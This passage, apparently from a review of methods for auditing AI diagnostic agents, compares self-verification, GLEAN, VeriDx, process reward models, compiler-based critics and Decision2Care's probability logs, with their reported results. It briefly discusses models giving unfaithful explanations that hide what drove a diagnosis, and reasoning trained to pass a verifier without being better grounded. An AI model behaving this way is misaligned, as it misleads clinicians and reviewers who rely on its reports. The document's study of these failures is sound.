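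One advantage of the step-by-step format over an explanation written at the end is that Dr. Hypothesis lists the leading diagnoses and their probabilities after each result. If the probability of pneumonia rose from 30% to 85% after the X-ray, the reviewer has some evidence that the X-ray influenced the diagnosis, and can check by repeating that round with a normal X-ray. The probabilities are also text that the model writes, so they need the same kind of check.

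King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, argue that a design that works with any model promotes auditability. Such a design lets a hospital compare several models on the same case. But it also makes the model easy to replace, and a reviewer who wants to repeat last year's diagnosis needs last year's version. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, Microsoft will give researchers the benchmark's evaluation code and its method for estimating costs. Outsiders could then repeat the scoring, but to repeat a diagnosis they would also need the panel's prompts, the model version and the gatekeeper's exact replies, including the results it invented.

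## Tests of verifiers that check a diagnosis against guidelines

In DeepRare, the language model that proposed a diagnosis also decided whether to keep it. Other developers give this job to a verifier that compares the diagnosis, or the steps behind it, with clinical guidelines. For example, GLEAN estimates the probability that a diagnosis is right, and VeriDx lists what a model still has to check before settling on one.

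### Why a model is a weak judge of its own answers

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. For example, anyone can check a solution to an equation by substituting it into the equation. Checking is not easier in this way for a model that has misread a scan, because it must read the same scan again.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six small, open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered questions from five datasets and then judged, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were mistaken.

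To test whether the models were simply lenient judges, the researchers had each model judge wrong answers from all six without saying which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, every model was more likely to accept its own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times higher than for other models' errors. A model that accepted 60% of other models' errors, for example, would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

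When the models reworked a question without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time, so their repeated errors did not come only from deferring to an answer they could see. Feeding the verdicts back to the models for five rounds of self-correction lowered mean accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%.

Asking a narrower question helped somewhat. In a procedure called MirageCheck, the model generates a rival answer and identifies a difference between the two answers that would be visible in the image, such as which lung contains a shadow. It then inspects the image for that difference alone, with both answers hidden, and keeps the original answer only if the observation supports it. This reduced the share of wrong answers accepted to 39.5%. But balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, was only 61.2%, compared with 50%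 for guessing.

A second model may not be much more independent. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, warns that a judge may give high scores to errors that its whole model family fails to recognise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they come from the same developer, and also when they are individually more accurate. A stronger judge is therefore not necessarily more independent. A guideline can supply information that both models lack.

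### How GLEAN turns guideline checks into a probability

Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, designed GLEAN for agents that diagnose in steps, such as reading the history, examining the patient and ordering a scan. Once the agent has given a diagnosis, GLEAN retrieves one or three guidelines whose titles match it. For each step, a judge model receives the earlier steps, the new finding, the agent's reasoning and action, and a guideline. It must answer YES if the patient's information clearly supports the step and the step fits the guideline, and NO otherwise. The rating s comes from the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two words:

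s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

GLEAN combines the ratings in roughly the way that findings combine in a diagnosis. In the earlier example, crackles were eight times as common in patients with pneumonia as in the others, so hearing them multiplied the odds of pneumonia by eight. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms. For an agent's steps, the rule would be:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log [P(step | diagnosis right) / P(step | diagnosis wrong)]

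Nobody can calculate the last term for a step written in free text, so GLEAN replaces it with the log-odds of the rating, log(s / (1 − s)). A rating of 0.5 adds nothing, a higher rating adds support and a lower one subtracts it. The total for a run of T steps is:

S = Σ β^(T−t) log(s_t / (1 − s_t)), summed over steps t = 1 to T

The discount factor β is 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the next. Zhang and colleagues chose this because early steps rest on little information and their ratings are noisy.

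Suppose that a judge rates four steps at 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95:

| Step | Rating | Log-odds | Running total, no discount | Running total, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.90 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Examination | 0.40 | −0.41 | 1.79 | 0.69 |
| Blood tests | 0.70 | 0.85 | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| Scan | 0.95 | 2.94 | 5.58 | 3.54 |

Converted directly into probabilities, the two totals would be 99.6% and 97.2%. Neither figure can be trusted, because a judge's ratings are not real measurements of evidence, and several steps may rest on the same finding. GLEAN therefore learns from experience what a given total is worth, using logistic regression:

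P(diagnosis right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wS + b))

The method fits the weight w and the constant b to 100 runs whose outcomes are known. Many pairs would fit so few runs about equally well, so the Bayesian version draws 2,000 plausible pairs and averages their predictions to avoid relying too heavily on any one. If w were 0.6 and b were −1 (both invented here), a total of 3.54 would give a probability of 75%. When GLEAN uses three guidelines, it calculates one total from the average rating at each step and another from the lowest rating, and gives each total its own weight.

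The discount gives later steps more weight, so the order of the steps matters. If the scan had received the 0.4 and the examination the 0.95, the total would be 1.03 and the probability 41%. The extra weight is often reasonable, since a scan may settle a diagnosis that an examination only suggests. But in a four-step run the first step counts for one-eighth as much as the last, so an early mistake may barely change the final probability. A reviewer who wants to know where the reasoning went wrong therefore needs the rating for each step. Even then, the reviewer cannot tell what was wrong with a step, because the judge answers with one word.

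If the probability is too close to 50%, GLEAN gathers more evidence. The trigger is an entropy above 0.5, which corresponds to probabilities between about 20% and 80% if the system uses natural logarithms. GLEAN then adds another guideline for the proposed diagnosis and two for competing diagnoses. It reduces the rating of any step that also fits a competitor:

corrected log-odds = log-odds of s − 0.2 × log-odds of s_rival

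Here s_rival is the step's highest rating under the guidelines for competing diagnoses. If the scan is rated 0.90 under one of those guidelines, the scan's original rating falls from 0.95 to about 0.92.

### What GLEAN's results support

The researchers tested GLEAN on MIMIC-IV patients with diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel), cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B, diagnosed the patients, and each also judged its own runs. The test set for each model contained 2,000 runs, half of them correct.

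Two measures summarise the results. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct run receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the probabilities rank the runs. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. A probability of 75% scores 0.06 if the diagnosis is right and 0.56 if it is wrong. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

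Each cell in this table gives the AUROC followed by the Brier score for Qwen3-30B:

| Method | Diverticulitis | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges from its own knowledge | 0.79, 0.25 | 0.74, 0.29 | 0.75, 0.28 |
| Agreement among 16 runs | 0.91, 0.16 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.82, 0.21 |
| GLEAN, one guideline | 0.91, 0.13 | 0.89, 0.13 | 0.84, 0.17 |
| GLEAN, three guidelines | 0.98, 0.06 | 0.96, 0.08 | 0.89, 0.14 |
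| GLEAN, three guidelines and extra evidence | 0.99, 0.05 | 0.96, 0.08 | 0.91, 0.12 |

On two of the three diseases, the model's own judgement had a worse Brier score than always answering 50%. GLEAN's advantage over agreement among runs was small with one guideline and much larger with three.

A model that judges diagnoses poorly on its own can therefore still be a useful judge when given a guideline. Swapping the judges supports this, since Qwen3-30B's AUROC on the smaller model's runs was 0.920, barely above the 0.914 the smaller model achieved when judging its own runs. In this test, using the same model as agent and judge barely worsened the ranking of diagnoses.

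Zhang and colleagues also used GLEAN to choose among 16 attempts at each case, and report that average accuracy across the two models rose from 55.6% to 77.5%. The smaller model rose from 52.2% to 76.6% and the larger from 58.9% to 78.3%. Much of this gain comes from having more attempts. Choosing the most common answer, with no verifier, reached an average of 69.7%, so the guideline checks account for about 8 of the 22 points. A model that chose by its own judgement reached only 57.6%.

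The checks also require many extra model calls. The paper reports that GLEAN with three guidelines needs 14 calls to judge one run, while agreement needs about 78 calls to produce its 16 runs. Choosing among 16 runs with GLEAN therefore takes those 78 calls plus about 224 for judging, although each judging call produces only one word.

An ablation with Qwen2.5-7B suggests that the content of the guideline matters. AUROC was 0.63 with an empty guideline, 0.76 with a short abstract and 0.86 with the full text. However, the published prompt does not state the proposed diagnosis separately, so a judge with an empty guideline might not have had the name of the disease until the agent gave it. Part of the improvement from 0.63 to 0.76 may therefore come from the name. The improvement from 0.76 to 0.86 is better evidence that the judge used the medical content, since the abstract would normally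 name the disease too.

Choosing guidelines by the proposed diagnosis can also favour that diagnosis. If an agent mistakes an inflamed gallbladder for pancreatitis, GLEAN retrieves a guideline on pancreatitis. Abdominal pain, vomiting and a blood test for pancreatic enzymes would all fit that guideline, and the judge might approve every step. The comparison with competing diagnoses addresses this problem, but it starts only when the probability is uncertain, so it does not check a wrong diagnosis that GLEAN confidently accepts.

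GLEAN took the competing diagnoses from those that models had generated for other patients with the same disease. This makes them realistic, but it depends on knowing the patient's true disease group, which a hospital would not know in advance. When the agent's diagnosis is wrong, the pool is also likely to contain the right one. The results from the extra evidence may therefore be somewhat optimistic. The results with three guidelines alone do not have this problem and are nearly as good.

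Three clinicians reviewed 50 runs alongside GLEAN's probabilities and rated the probabilities 4.12 out of 5 for usefulness. They also marked the first mistaken step in each run and agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The paper does not report whether GLEAN's ratings fell at the steps the clinicians marked, which would have tested more directly whether GLEAN can locate an error.

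### How VeriDx tracks what a diagnosis still requires

An agent can take a step that fits a guideline and still omit another that the guideline requires. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) focuses on these omissions. Once the agent names a disease, it has to meet the obligations listed in a profile of that disease. The profile describes the typical presentation, findings for and against the disease, similar diseases to rule out, information to look for, essential tests and the criteria for settling on the diagnosis. A language model extracted profiles for most lung diseases from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents, and physicians reviewed the profiles.

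VeriDx matches each diagnosis on a model's list to a profile and marks every obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. If a model proposed pneumonia for the 81-year-old woman, the crackles and the white patch on the X-ray would satisfy the requirement for typical findings. A profile might also require the model to rule out a blood clot in the lung. With no test for a clot, that obligation would be unresolved, because VeriDx does not treat a missing result as a negative one. If the model then declared the case closed, it would violate the conditions for settling on a diagnosis, and VeriDx would report premature closure. Unlike a GLEAN rating of 0.4, this report gives a reviewer a specific complaint to check.

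VeriDx can also revise the model's answer, but it cannot rewrite the whole answer. It may remove a diagnosis only if the record contains explicit evidence against it. It may also add a similar disease that the model missed, add tests, or delay the final diagnosis. Later prompts list the diagnoses VeriDx has excluded, with an instruction not to bring them back. If VeriDx misreads a finding and removes the right disease, this instruction makes the mistake hard to undo. Cao and Chen acknowledge that early extraction errors can spread in this way.

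They tested the system on 188 difficult lung cases, each divided into three stages. At each stage the model received only the results of tests it had ordered or evidence relevant to its current list. A language model graded the answers by comparing them with specialists' answers. The scores below are for GPT-5.5, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| What the judge graded | GPT-5.5 alone | VeriDx revises only the diagnoses | VeriDx revises only the tests | Full VeriDx |
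|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list of diagnoses | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Revision after new results | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Choice of tests | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Final diagnosis | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Use of evidence and transparency | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Treatment plan | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The transparency score, which is the closest to grounding, rose by only 0.05. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the same amount, and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.03. VeriDx made the work-up more complete, but it hardly changed how well the models justified their conclusions.

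Removing the profiles lowered the score for revision from 0.68 to 0.36 and the score for tests from 0.64 to 0.33. The treatment score fell to 0.48, below the 0.61 that GPT-5.5 achieved with no verifier. Without profiles, the verifier has to rely on what the model already knows, and here it seems to have made treatment worse.

The other components had narrower effects. Removing the comparison with the typical picture lowered the score for the final diagnosis from 0.71 to 0.64, and removing the check for similar diseases lowered transparency from 0.84 to 0.74. Without the check on closure, the scores for revision and tests fell to 0.50 and 0.46. Replacing the extracted profiles with ones written by specialists improved no score by more than 0.03, so the automatic extraction appears to have been adequate for these diseases. However, if VeriDx has no profile for a disease, it may have a model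 write one, and the check then depends on the model's knowledge again.

### What the VeriDx scores reward

The largest gains are in the parts of the answer that VeriDx edits directly. Its profiles list essential tests, and it adds any that are missing from the plan. The judge then grades whether the plan contains the required tests. A higher score therefore shows that VeriDx works as intended, but it is weaker evidence that the model reasoned better.

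The rise in the final-diagnosis score, from 0.60 to 0.71, is more convincing because the model writes the final diagnosis itself, but the added tests provided results that the unaided model never saw. To separate better reasoning from more information, researchers could give the unaided model the same test results and compare the final diagnoses. They could also ask physicians to label the obligations independently, because the paper does not report how often VeriDx's labels were right.

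In another experiment, Cao and Chen replaced the models' intermediate steps with ones written by specialists. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 0.30 with its own steps, 0.36 with the specialists' first list of diagnoses and first test plan, and 0.88 when it also had their updated list and follow-up tests. Cao and Chen treat this last condition as an upper limit. That is safer than treating it as a measure of how much better reasoning would help, because the specialists' updated list probably contains the right disease, and the follow-up plan may name the test that confirms it. The model could then take the answer from the list.

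Oddly, in the same experiment, Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, scored higher for accuracy when it used its own steps (0.56) than Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.38) or GPT-5.5 (0.30). Within the Qwen family, accuracy fell as the models grew, from 0.56 at 14 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion and 0.43 at 72 billion.

The number of diagnoses each model listed may explain this. GPT-5.5 and Qwen2.5-14B had nearly the same recall, the share of correct diagnoses that a model listed (0.64 and 0.62). Their F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of listed diagnoses that were correct, imply a precision of roughly 0.28 for GPT-5.5 and 0.51 for Qwen. GPT-5.5 apparently found about as many correct diagnoses as Qwen but listed nearly twice as many in total. An accuracy measure that penalises extra diagnoses would rank it lower, even if a physician preferred the longer list in an unclear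 case.

### Models trained to score reasoning steps

A process reward model is a verifier trained on reasoning steps marked as right or wrong. It scores each new step, and developers can use the scores to choose among answers or as a reward for training another model. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a test for such models built from 6,500 medical questions. Each question has a correct chain of reasoning and a version with errors inserted, and 86 physicians helped review the material. In one example, the altered chain contains an invented blood test result at the fifth step but still reaches the right diagnosis, immature teratoma, a type of tumour.

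The main score averages how well a model identifies wrong steps and how well it recognises correct ones. GPT-5.4, the best general model, scored 75.4%. An existing medical process reward model scored 56.1% because it rejected many correct steps, although it caught 83.8% of the wrong ones. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on similar material scored 86.6%. It had an advantage because the same process had produced the errors in its training and test questions, and real errors may look different.

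The errors the trained model missed are more informative than its overall score. It caught 97.5% of steps with altered numbers, but only 68.8% of errors involving a missing safety check and 53.4% of those involving a missing prerequisite. An altered number is visible in the text, but a verifier can detect an omission only by comparing the text with what should be there. A disease profile specifies this in advance, which is a reason to combine the two methods.

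Zheng and colleagues also used their model to choose among 64 answers to each examination question. Choosing the answer whose reasoning scored highest was less accurate than a majority vote in five of six comparisons. Weighting the votes by these scores improved accuracy in all six, but by no more than 1.1 percentage points. A model can recognise many bad steps and still be poor at choosing the best answer, partly because flawed reasoning can lead to a good answer.

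Training on examination questions may also transfer poorly to hospital records. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Med-PRM, an existing process reward model, had AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.81, well below GLEAN's with three guidelines.

A verifier can also search for evidence. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier, Med-TIV, to look up medical abstracts and textbooks while judging a chain of reasoning. When Med-TIV chose among up to 32 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on MedQA rose from 61.0% to 75.3%, compared with 66.4% for a majority vote. Most of the gain came from training the verifier. In a separate comparison, the trained verifier reached 69.6% without search and 70.5% with it. Outside text made a much larger difference in GLEAN, perhaps because its judge had no special training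 and had to assess whole work-ups.

Other projects use step scores mainly to shape the reasoning. *FaithMed* (2026) rewards a model for each step that uses retrieved evidence properly. *MAPLE* (2026) uses a process reward model to help update the model while it is answering test questions. *EviGen* (2026) trains its verifier on five types of clinical error, and the verifier identifies the type correctly in 88.2% of the steps it flags. To test the verifier on a model's free-form explanations, the developers used another language model as judge, because reliable labels for each step would have required experts.

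Training a model against a verifier, rather than only checking its finished answers, carries the risk that its reasoning could pass the verifier more often without being better grounded. *C-MIG* (2026) points out that the competence of the model providing the rewards limits what the trained model can learn from them. If the reward model cannot detect a certain kind of error, training will not discourage that error and may reinforce it.

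### Critics that are not language models

A conventional program can also act as a verifier, and it will not share a language model's errors about medicine. *PathWISE* (Abioye, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used one to help turn five NHS cancer flowcharts into software. The flowcharts guide referral and triage, so the software routes patients rather than diagnosing them. Language models read each flowchart and write its rules in a formal medical language. A compiler, which translates such code into a form a computer can run, then checks the result. If the code is malformed, the compiler returns an error message and the model tries again.

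All 15 sets of rules, from five charts and three combinations of models, compiled after at most two rounds. Compiling is only weak evidence that the rules were medically complete. A separate check by a language model found that only 6% to 49% of the boxes in the charts were precise enough to compute, depending on the models used. One box, for example, refers to a "high risk of lung cancer" without defining high. PathWISE flags uncomputable boxes for a clinician and replaces each with the value "false". The rules still compile, but a patient follows a route only if every condition along it is true, so a single placeholder blocks that route. In a trial with 25 invented patients, PathWISE routed 18 correctly and referred the other seven for human review.

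The compiler also could not have detected that the colorectal chart gives two conflicting thresholds for a test called FIT, because either number makes valid code. The language model and an NHS England team independently found the contradiction.

A fixed program also carries over mistakes in its input. PathWISE uses an exact search to list every route through a chart, but a language model must first read the chart. Abioye and colleagues report 234 routes for the lung cancer chart in one place and 454 in another, probably because different models had read it. The search would return the same list each time for the same reading, even if the reading was wrong.

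The two kinds of critic are therefore useful for different errors. The table applies them to possible errors in the case of the 81-year-old woman:

| Error | Fixed program | Language model with a guideline |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation cites a fever, but the recorded temperature is normal | Catches it reliably if the temperature is in a structured field | Usually able to catch it, but may overlook it |
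| The explanation misreads the daughter's statement about illness at home | Cannot interpret free text | Can catch it by comparing the claim with the note |
| The model never ordered a required test | Catches it if someone has coded the requirement | Can catch it, especially with a list of required tests |
| The explanation treats a weak sign as decisive | Catches it only if someone has coded the sign's weight | Can catch it if the guideline discusses the sign |
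| The nurse's "pneumonia?" decided the answer, but the explanation cites only the crackles and X-ray | Cannot catch it | Cannot catch it |

Neither GLEAN nor VeriDx detects the last error, because nothing in the explanation is false or contrary to guidelines. GLEAN could rate every step highly, and VeriDx could mark every obligation as satisfied. Finding this error would require an ablation test.

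## Agents that record probabilities instead of prose

Ablation tests are slow to run on an agent that writes text, and free-text answers are hard to compare from run to run. Decision2Care, which Bao and colleagues built for emergency and intensive care, makes its decisions by answering set questions with probabilities instead of writing text. It finishes a diagnostic work-up in about two seconds, so repeating one with a piece of evidence removed takes little time.

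### Typed questions and fixed rules

Decision2Care has two parts. A decision model reads the current state of the case and gives a probability for every permitted answer to a question. A controller, which is ordinary software, turns those probabilities into actions.

The model answers two types of question. A Choice offers several named options, such as a physical examination, laboratory tests, imaging or the final diagnosis, and their probabilities add up to 1. A Noul is a yes/no question, such as whether to order a lipase test now, and has a single probability. The controller carries out the most probable action and orders a test if its probability reaches 0.5. It adds the result to the state of the case before the next round. An average case took 233 questions, sent in 14 batches.

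For the final diagnosis, the model works down ICD-10-CM, the American catalogue of diagnosis codes, from chapter to block to category to individual code. The score of a code is the product of the probabilities along the way:

score = P(chapter) × P(block | chapter) × P(category | block) × P(code | category)

Hypothetical values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 would give a score of 0.32. A disease's probability can be split among several codes that describe it, so the controller presents the close contenders to the model again in a final Choice.

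The main decision model was Jev, a commercial product. Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive judgement. Jev returns probabilities for options the user has defined in advance, instead of writing text. Almeida, who founded the company that sells Jev, writes that it cannot hallucinate. This is true in the sense that it cannot order a test that does not exist, but it can still give a high probability to the wrong diagnosis.

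### A pulmonary embolism, step by step

One patient had pain in the right upper abdomen shortly after surgeons removed the gallbladder. The cause was a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung.

From the patient's history alone, Decision2Care assigned a probability of 0.89 to cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) and 0.05 to pulmonary embolism. The patient's gallbladder had already been removed, but the history listed cholecystitis as the reason for the removal. The probability of embolism rose to 0.45 after an abdominal CT scan and to 0.96 after a chest CT scan. The chest scan raised the odds of embolism by a factor of about 29, from about 0.8:1 to 24:1.

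Bao and colleagues obtained these probabilities after the run, by querying the saved state at each step with a separate question about the differential diagnosis. The controller had chosen the tests using a different set of probabilities, those of the possible next actions. The differential can also disagree with the coded diagnosis at the end of a work-up. Across all cases, the true disease ranked first in the differential in 93.3% of runs, while the coded diagnosis was correct in 86.5%. The differential is an easier question because it offers only the 12 diseases in the study and "other".

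### The test on 546 admissions

Bao and colleagues ran Decision2Care five times on each of 546 MIMIC-IV emergency admissions that covered 12 diseases. They compared it with MIRA-v2, a successor to MIRA, an agent that writes out its reasoning and test requests. They ran MIRA-v2 with three different language models.

| | Decision2Care | MIRA-v2 with GPT-OSS-120B | MIRA-v2 with GLM-5 | MIRA-v2 with Claude Sonnet 5 |
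|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all diseases | 86.5% | 86.1% | 89.9% | 91.7% |
| Correct, cholecystitis | 77.7% | 81.2% | 85.7% | 91.0% |
| Median time per case | 2.2 s | 92.7 s | 92.4 s | 100.1 s |
| Cost per case | $0.002 | $0.038 | $0.127 | $0.146 |

Decision2Care was significantly less accurate than MIRA-v2 running either of the two stronger models. Cholecystitis accounted for more than half of each accuracy gap. Of Decision2Care's 144 wrong answers for that disease, 103 were codes for gallstones without an inflamed gallbladder, so it had usually identified the right organ but missed the inflammation. Two other decision models scored 80.6% and 87.8% on the same patients, which suggests the weakness was due more to Jev than to the question format.

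The two systems received slightly different information. In 164 cases, the history given to Decision2Care included events from the emergency department, whereas MIRA-v2 had to question a simulated patient that was instructed to limit what it disclosed about those events. This probably gave Decision2Care only a small advantage, because its accuracy on the seven diseases from the original MIRA-v2 benchmark, weighted to a fixed mix of diseases, was 84.6% with or without those cases.

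### Removing a result and asking again

Bao and colleagues tested which sources of information the diagnoses depended on by rebuilding each finished chart without one source and asking for the diagnosis again.

| Removed from the chart | Cases that had it | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CT reports | 303 | −24.4 points |
| Ultrasound reports | 146 | −16.4 points |
| Lipase and amylase, all diseases | 152 | −9.9 points |
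| Lipase and amylase, pancreatitis only | 37 | −54.1 points |

An inflamed pancreas leaks the enzymes lipase and amylase into the blood, and guidelines base the diagnosis of pancreatitis on them. Without these enzyme results, Decision2Care correctly diagnosed 20 fewer of the 37 pancreatitis cases. Chance cannot explain a drop this large, since overall accuracy varied by only about one point between runs. Removing any other single source of information left accuracy in pancreatitis unchanged.

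Across all diseases, removing the routine blood tests, the physical examination or the vital signs changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points, although the CT reports may have made them redundant.

The 54-point fall measures how much the final judgement depended on the enzymes once the chart was complete. It does not show how the agent would perform in a hospital that could not measure them, because the agent might then have ordered a scan and reached the same diagnosis.

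In another experiment, Bao and colleagues did repeat the whole work-up, after replacing the results that confirm each disease with normal ones. The agent then named the recorded disease in only 22.2% of cases, and its average confidence fell from 0.65 to 0.38. The researchers count those 22.2% as correct, but they are hard to interpret. The edited records contain strong evidence against the disease, so the agent may have been wrong to keep the diagnosis in some of these cases.

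A reviewer who examines a single patient has to allow for chance, because Jev does not always return the same answer to the same request. The final diagnosis differed across the five runs in 95 of the 546 cases, or about one in six. The reviewer therefore needs repeated runs with nothing removed, a control that the ablation test by Bolla and colleagues lacked. Each run takes two seconds, so this control is easy to add.

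### Confidence and the four confident errors

After each work-up, the model answers one more Noul, on whether the proposed diagnosis is the main reason for the admission. Bao and colleagues use the probability as a confidence score and send cases below 0.70 to a clinician. In the run they analysed most closely, 269 of the 546 cases (49.3%) reached that threshold, and 265 of those diagnoses (98.5%) were correct. Of the 71 errors in that run, 67 were among the cases sent for review.

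The score ranked right diagnoses above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83, about as well as MIRA-v2's measure (0.83 to 0.87), which requires five complete work-ups of each patient.

Nearly half of the confident diagnoses (130 of 269) were appendicitis, and all 130 were correct. Of the other 139, 135 were correct (97.1%). Decision2Care was confident about only 1 of 21 patients with pneumonia and none of the 13 with heart failure, so a hospital that used this threshold would still have to review nearly all such patients.

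All four confident errors involved the gallbladder, bile ducts or pancreas. In each, one imaging report raised the confidence from 0.23–0.47 to 0.72–0.85. When the researchers removed that report and asked again, three of the four diagnoses became correct.

The fourth patient had pancreatitis caused by gallstones. An ultrasound report described the findings as "compatible with acute cholecystitis", and the agent adopted that diagnosis without testing pancreatic enzymes. Adding the patient's actual lipase result did not change the diagnosis, but it lowered the agent's confidence to 0.62, which would have sent the case to a clinician. The log therefore revealed both the misleading report and the missing test.

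One of the other three may not be a medical error. The patient's CT scan was taken the day after the gallbladder operation. The agent coded the abdominal bleeding described in the report, while the hospital had recorded the cholecystitis that led to the operation.

These removals explain the errors but cannot prevent them, because nobody knows in advance which report will mislead, and removing CT reports from every chart made the agent much less accurate. Bao and colleagues suggest that a second model could read the scan itself when the diagnosis depends mainly on a single CT report.

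### How far to trust the numbers

According to AI Engineer's company profile *Jev CEO* (2026), the aim of Jev's training is good calibration. Decision2Care's confidence score is not well calibrated, since it averaged 0.65 while 86.5% of the diagnoses were correct. Bao and colleagues use the score only to rank cases and write that a hospital would have to check the score's calibration and set its own thresholds.

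A model that is well calibrated on one task may be poorly calibrated on another. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, measured the average gap between stated probabilities and actual results for an openly available model of the same type. The gap was between 0.03 and 0.06 on examination questions and published cases, but 0.29 for predicting which patients would die in hospital. A simple correction based on 50 to 200 local patients reduced it to 0.007. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that no decision model had a practical calibration advantage over GPT-6 Sol, and also recommends validation for each task.

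Decision models also seem to be better at finding an answer in a text than at weighing findings. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos et al., 2026) tested four of them, including Jev, on 86 tasks. The best model for each task averaged an AUROC of 0.93 when a text stated the answer and 0.83 when the model had to judge it from several pieces of information. In emergency triage, the best model chose the right urgency level for 56% of patients, compared with 85% for nurses.

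Two of the four models are adapted from ordinary language models, so they could be compared directly with the originals. The originals, which could reason in text first, were 3 and 5 points more accurate over 32 tasks, and 11 and 15 points more accurate on the five that required clinical judgement. Yang and colleagues suggest that decision models lack the intermediate steps in which to combine findings.

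This fits the pattern of Decision2Care's confident errors. A radiologist's report often states or nearly states a diagnosis, so a model that is good at extracting stated answers will do well when the report is right. In the pancreatitis case, the agent needed to weigh the report against the other evidence.

### What the log can prove

Decision2Care's log is reliable evidence about the controller. If the log shows a probability of 0.62 for a lipase test, a reviewer knows why the controller ordered it, because the controller follows a fixed rule that anyone can read. The log also records the other available options and how the model rated them. Re-runs show which inputs changed the answer.

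Decision2Care avoids unfaithful explanations because it gives none, so its log cannot show why the model output 0.62. The medical knowledge is in Jev's parameters, which nobody can read as medical rules. In the embolism case, the log shows that the model rated cholecystitis at 0.89 in a patient without a gallbladder, but it contains no reason for that figure. The model may have responded to the word "cholecystitis" in the history, but this remains a guess until someone deletes the word and repeats the question.

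The developers also decide which answers are possible. When Bao and colleagues used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a general language model, in place of Jev, they calculated the probability of option k as:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / Σ exp(ℓ_j), summed over all options j

Here ℓ_k is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the letter for option k. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1 even if every option is a poor fit, so including an "other" option helps. In a patient with a severe headache, a brain bleed was the most probable option, at 0.79, until a normal head scan made "other" the most probable. Meningitis, the true disease, became the most probable only after the results of a spinal fluid test. But a reviewer cannot learn from a high probability for "other" which unlisted disease the model would have favoured.

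Older diagnostic programs reasoned in ways that people could inspect. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the early 1970s, identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of several hundred if-then rules. Under one rule, if an organism stained Gram-positive, was round and grew in chains, there was suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.7, that it was a streptococcus. MYCIN worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the rules that could support it, and prompted the physician for missing facts. The physician could ask why a fact was needed or how MYCIN had reached a conclusion, and the program displayed the relevant rules.

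Those explanations were faithful by design because the program displayed the rule it had applied. They could still be medically wrong, and the weights were experts' estimates rather than measured frequencies. Specialists also had to write and maintain every rule for one narrow field of medicine. Decision2Care keeps readable rules for the controller but leaves the medical judgement to a model trained on text. Its developers could therefore add five diseases by writing new questions, but a reviewer can no longer read how the system gets from a finding to a diagnosis.

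### Who controls the model

Jev belongs to TypeSafe AI, which has a large commercial interest in results like these. TypeSafe AI's *TypeSafe A raises Series AI* (2026) reports that the company raised $870 million at a $7.5 billion valuation. Bao and colleagues received no specific funding for the study and declare no financial tie to the company. Several of them worked on MIRA or MIRA-v2, so they had little reason to make the comparison system look weak.

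A more practical problem is that an audit depends on a company's model. The study used version 1.13.0 of Jev. Version 1.14.0 had a similar average accuracy in the same test (85.6%), but it could give a different answer for a particular patient. If the company withdraws the old version, a hospital can still read its log but can no longer re-run the model to check it.

Bao and colleagues therefore tried two models that a hospital can store and run on its own hardware. A decision model from Perplexity AI reached 85.9%, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reached 87.2%, so typed questions do not seem to require a specialised product. But models can differ greatly on a single disease. Among the 15 patients with pulmonary embolism, Jev was right in 92.0% of runs and Qwen in 70.7%. A hospital that changes models would have to test the new one on each disease.

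## Benchmarks that score the reasoning as well as the diagnosis

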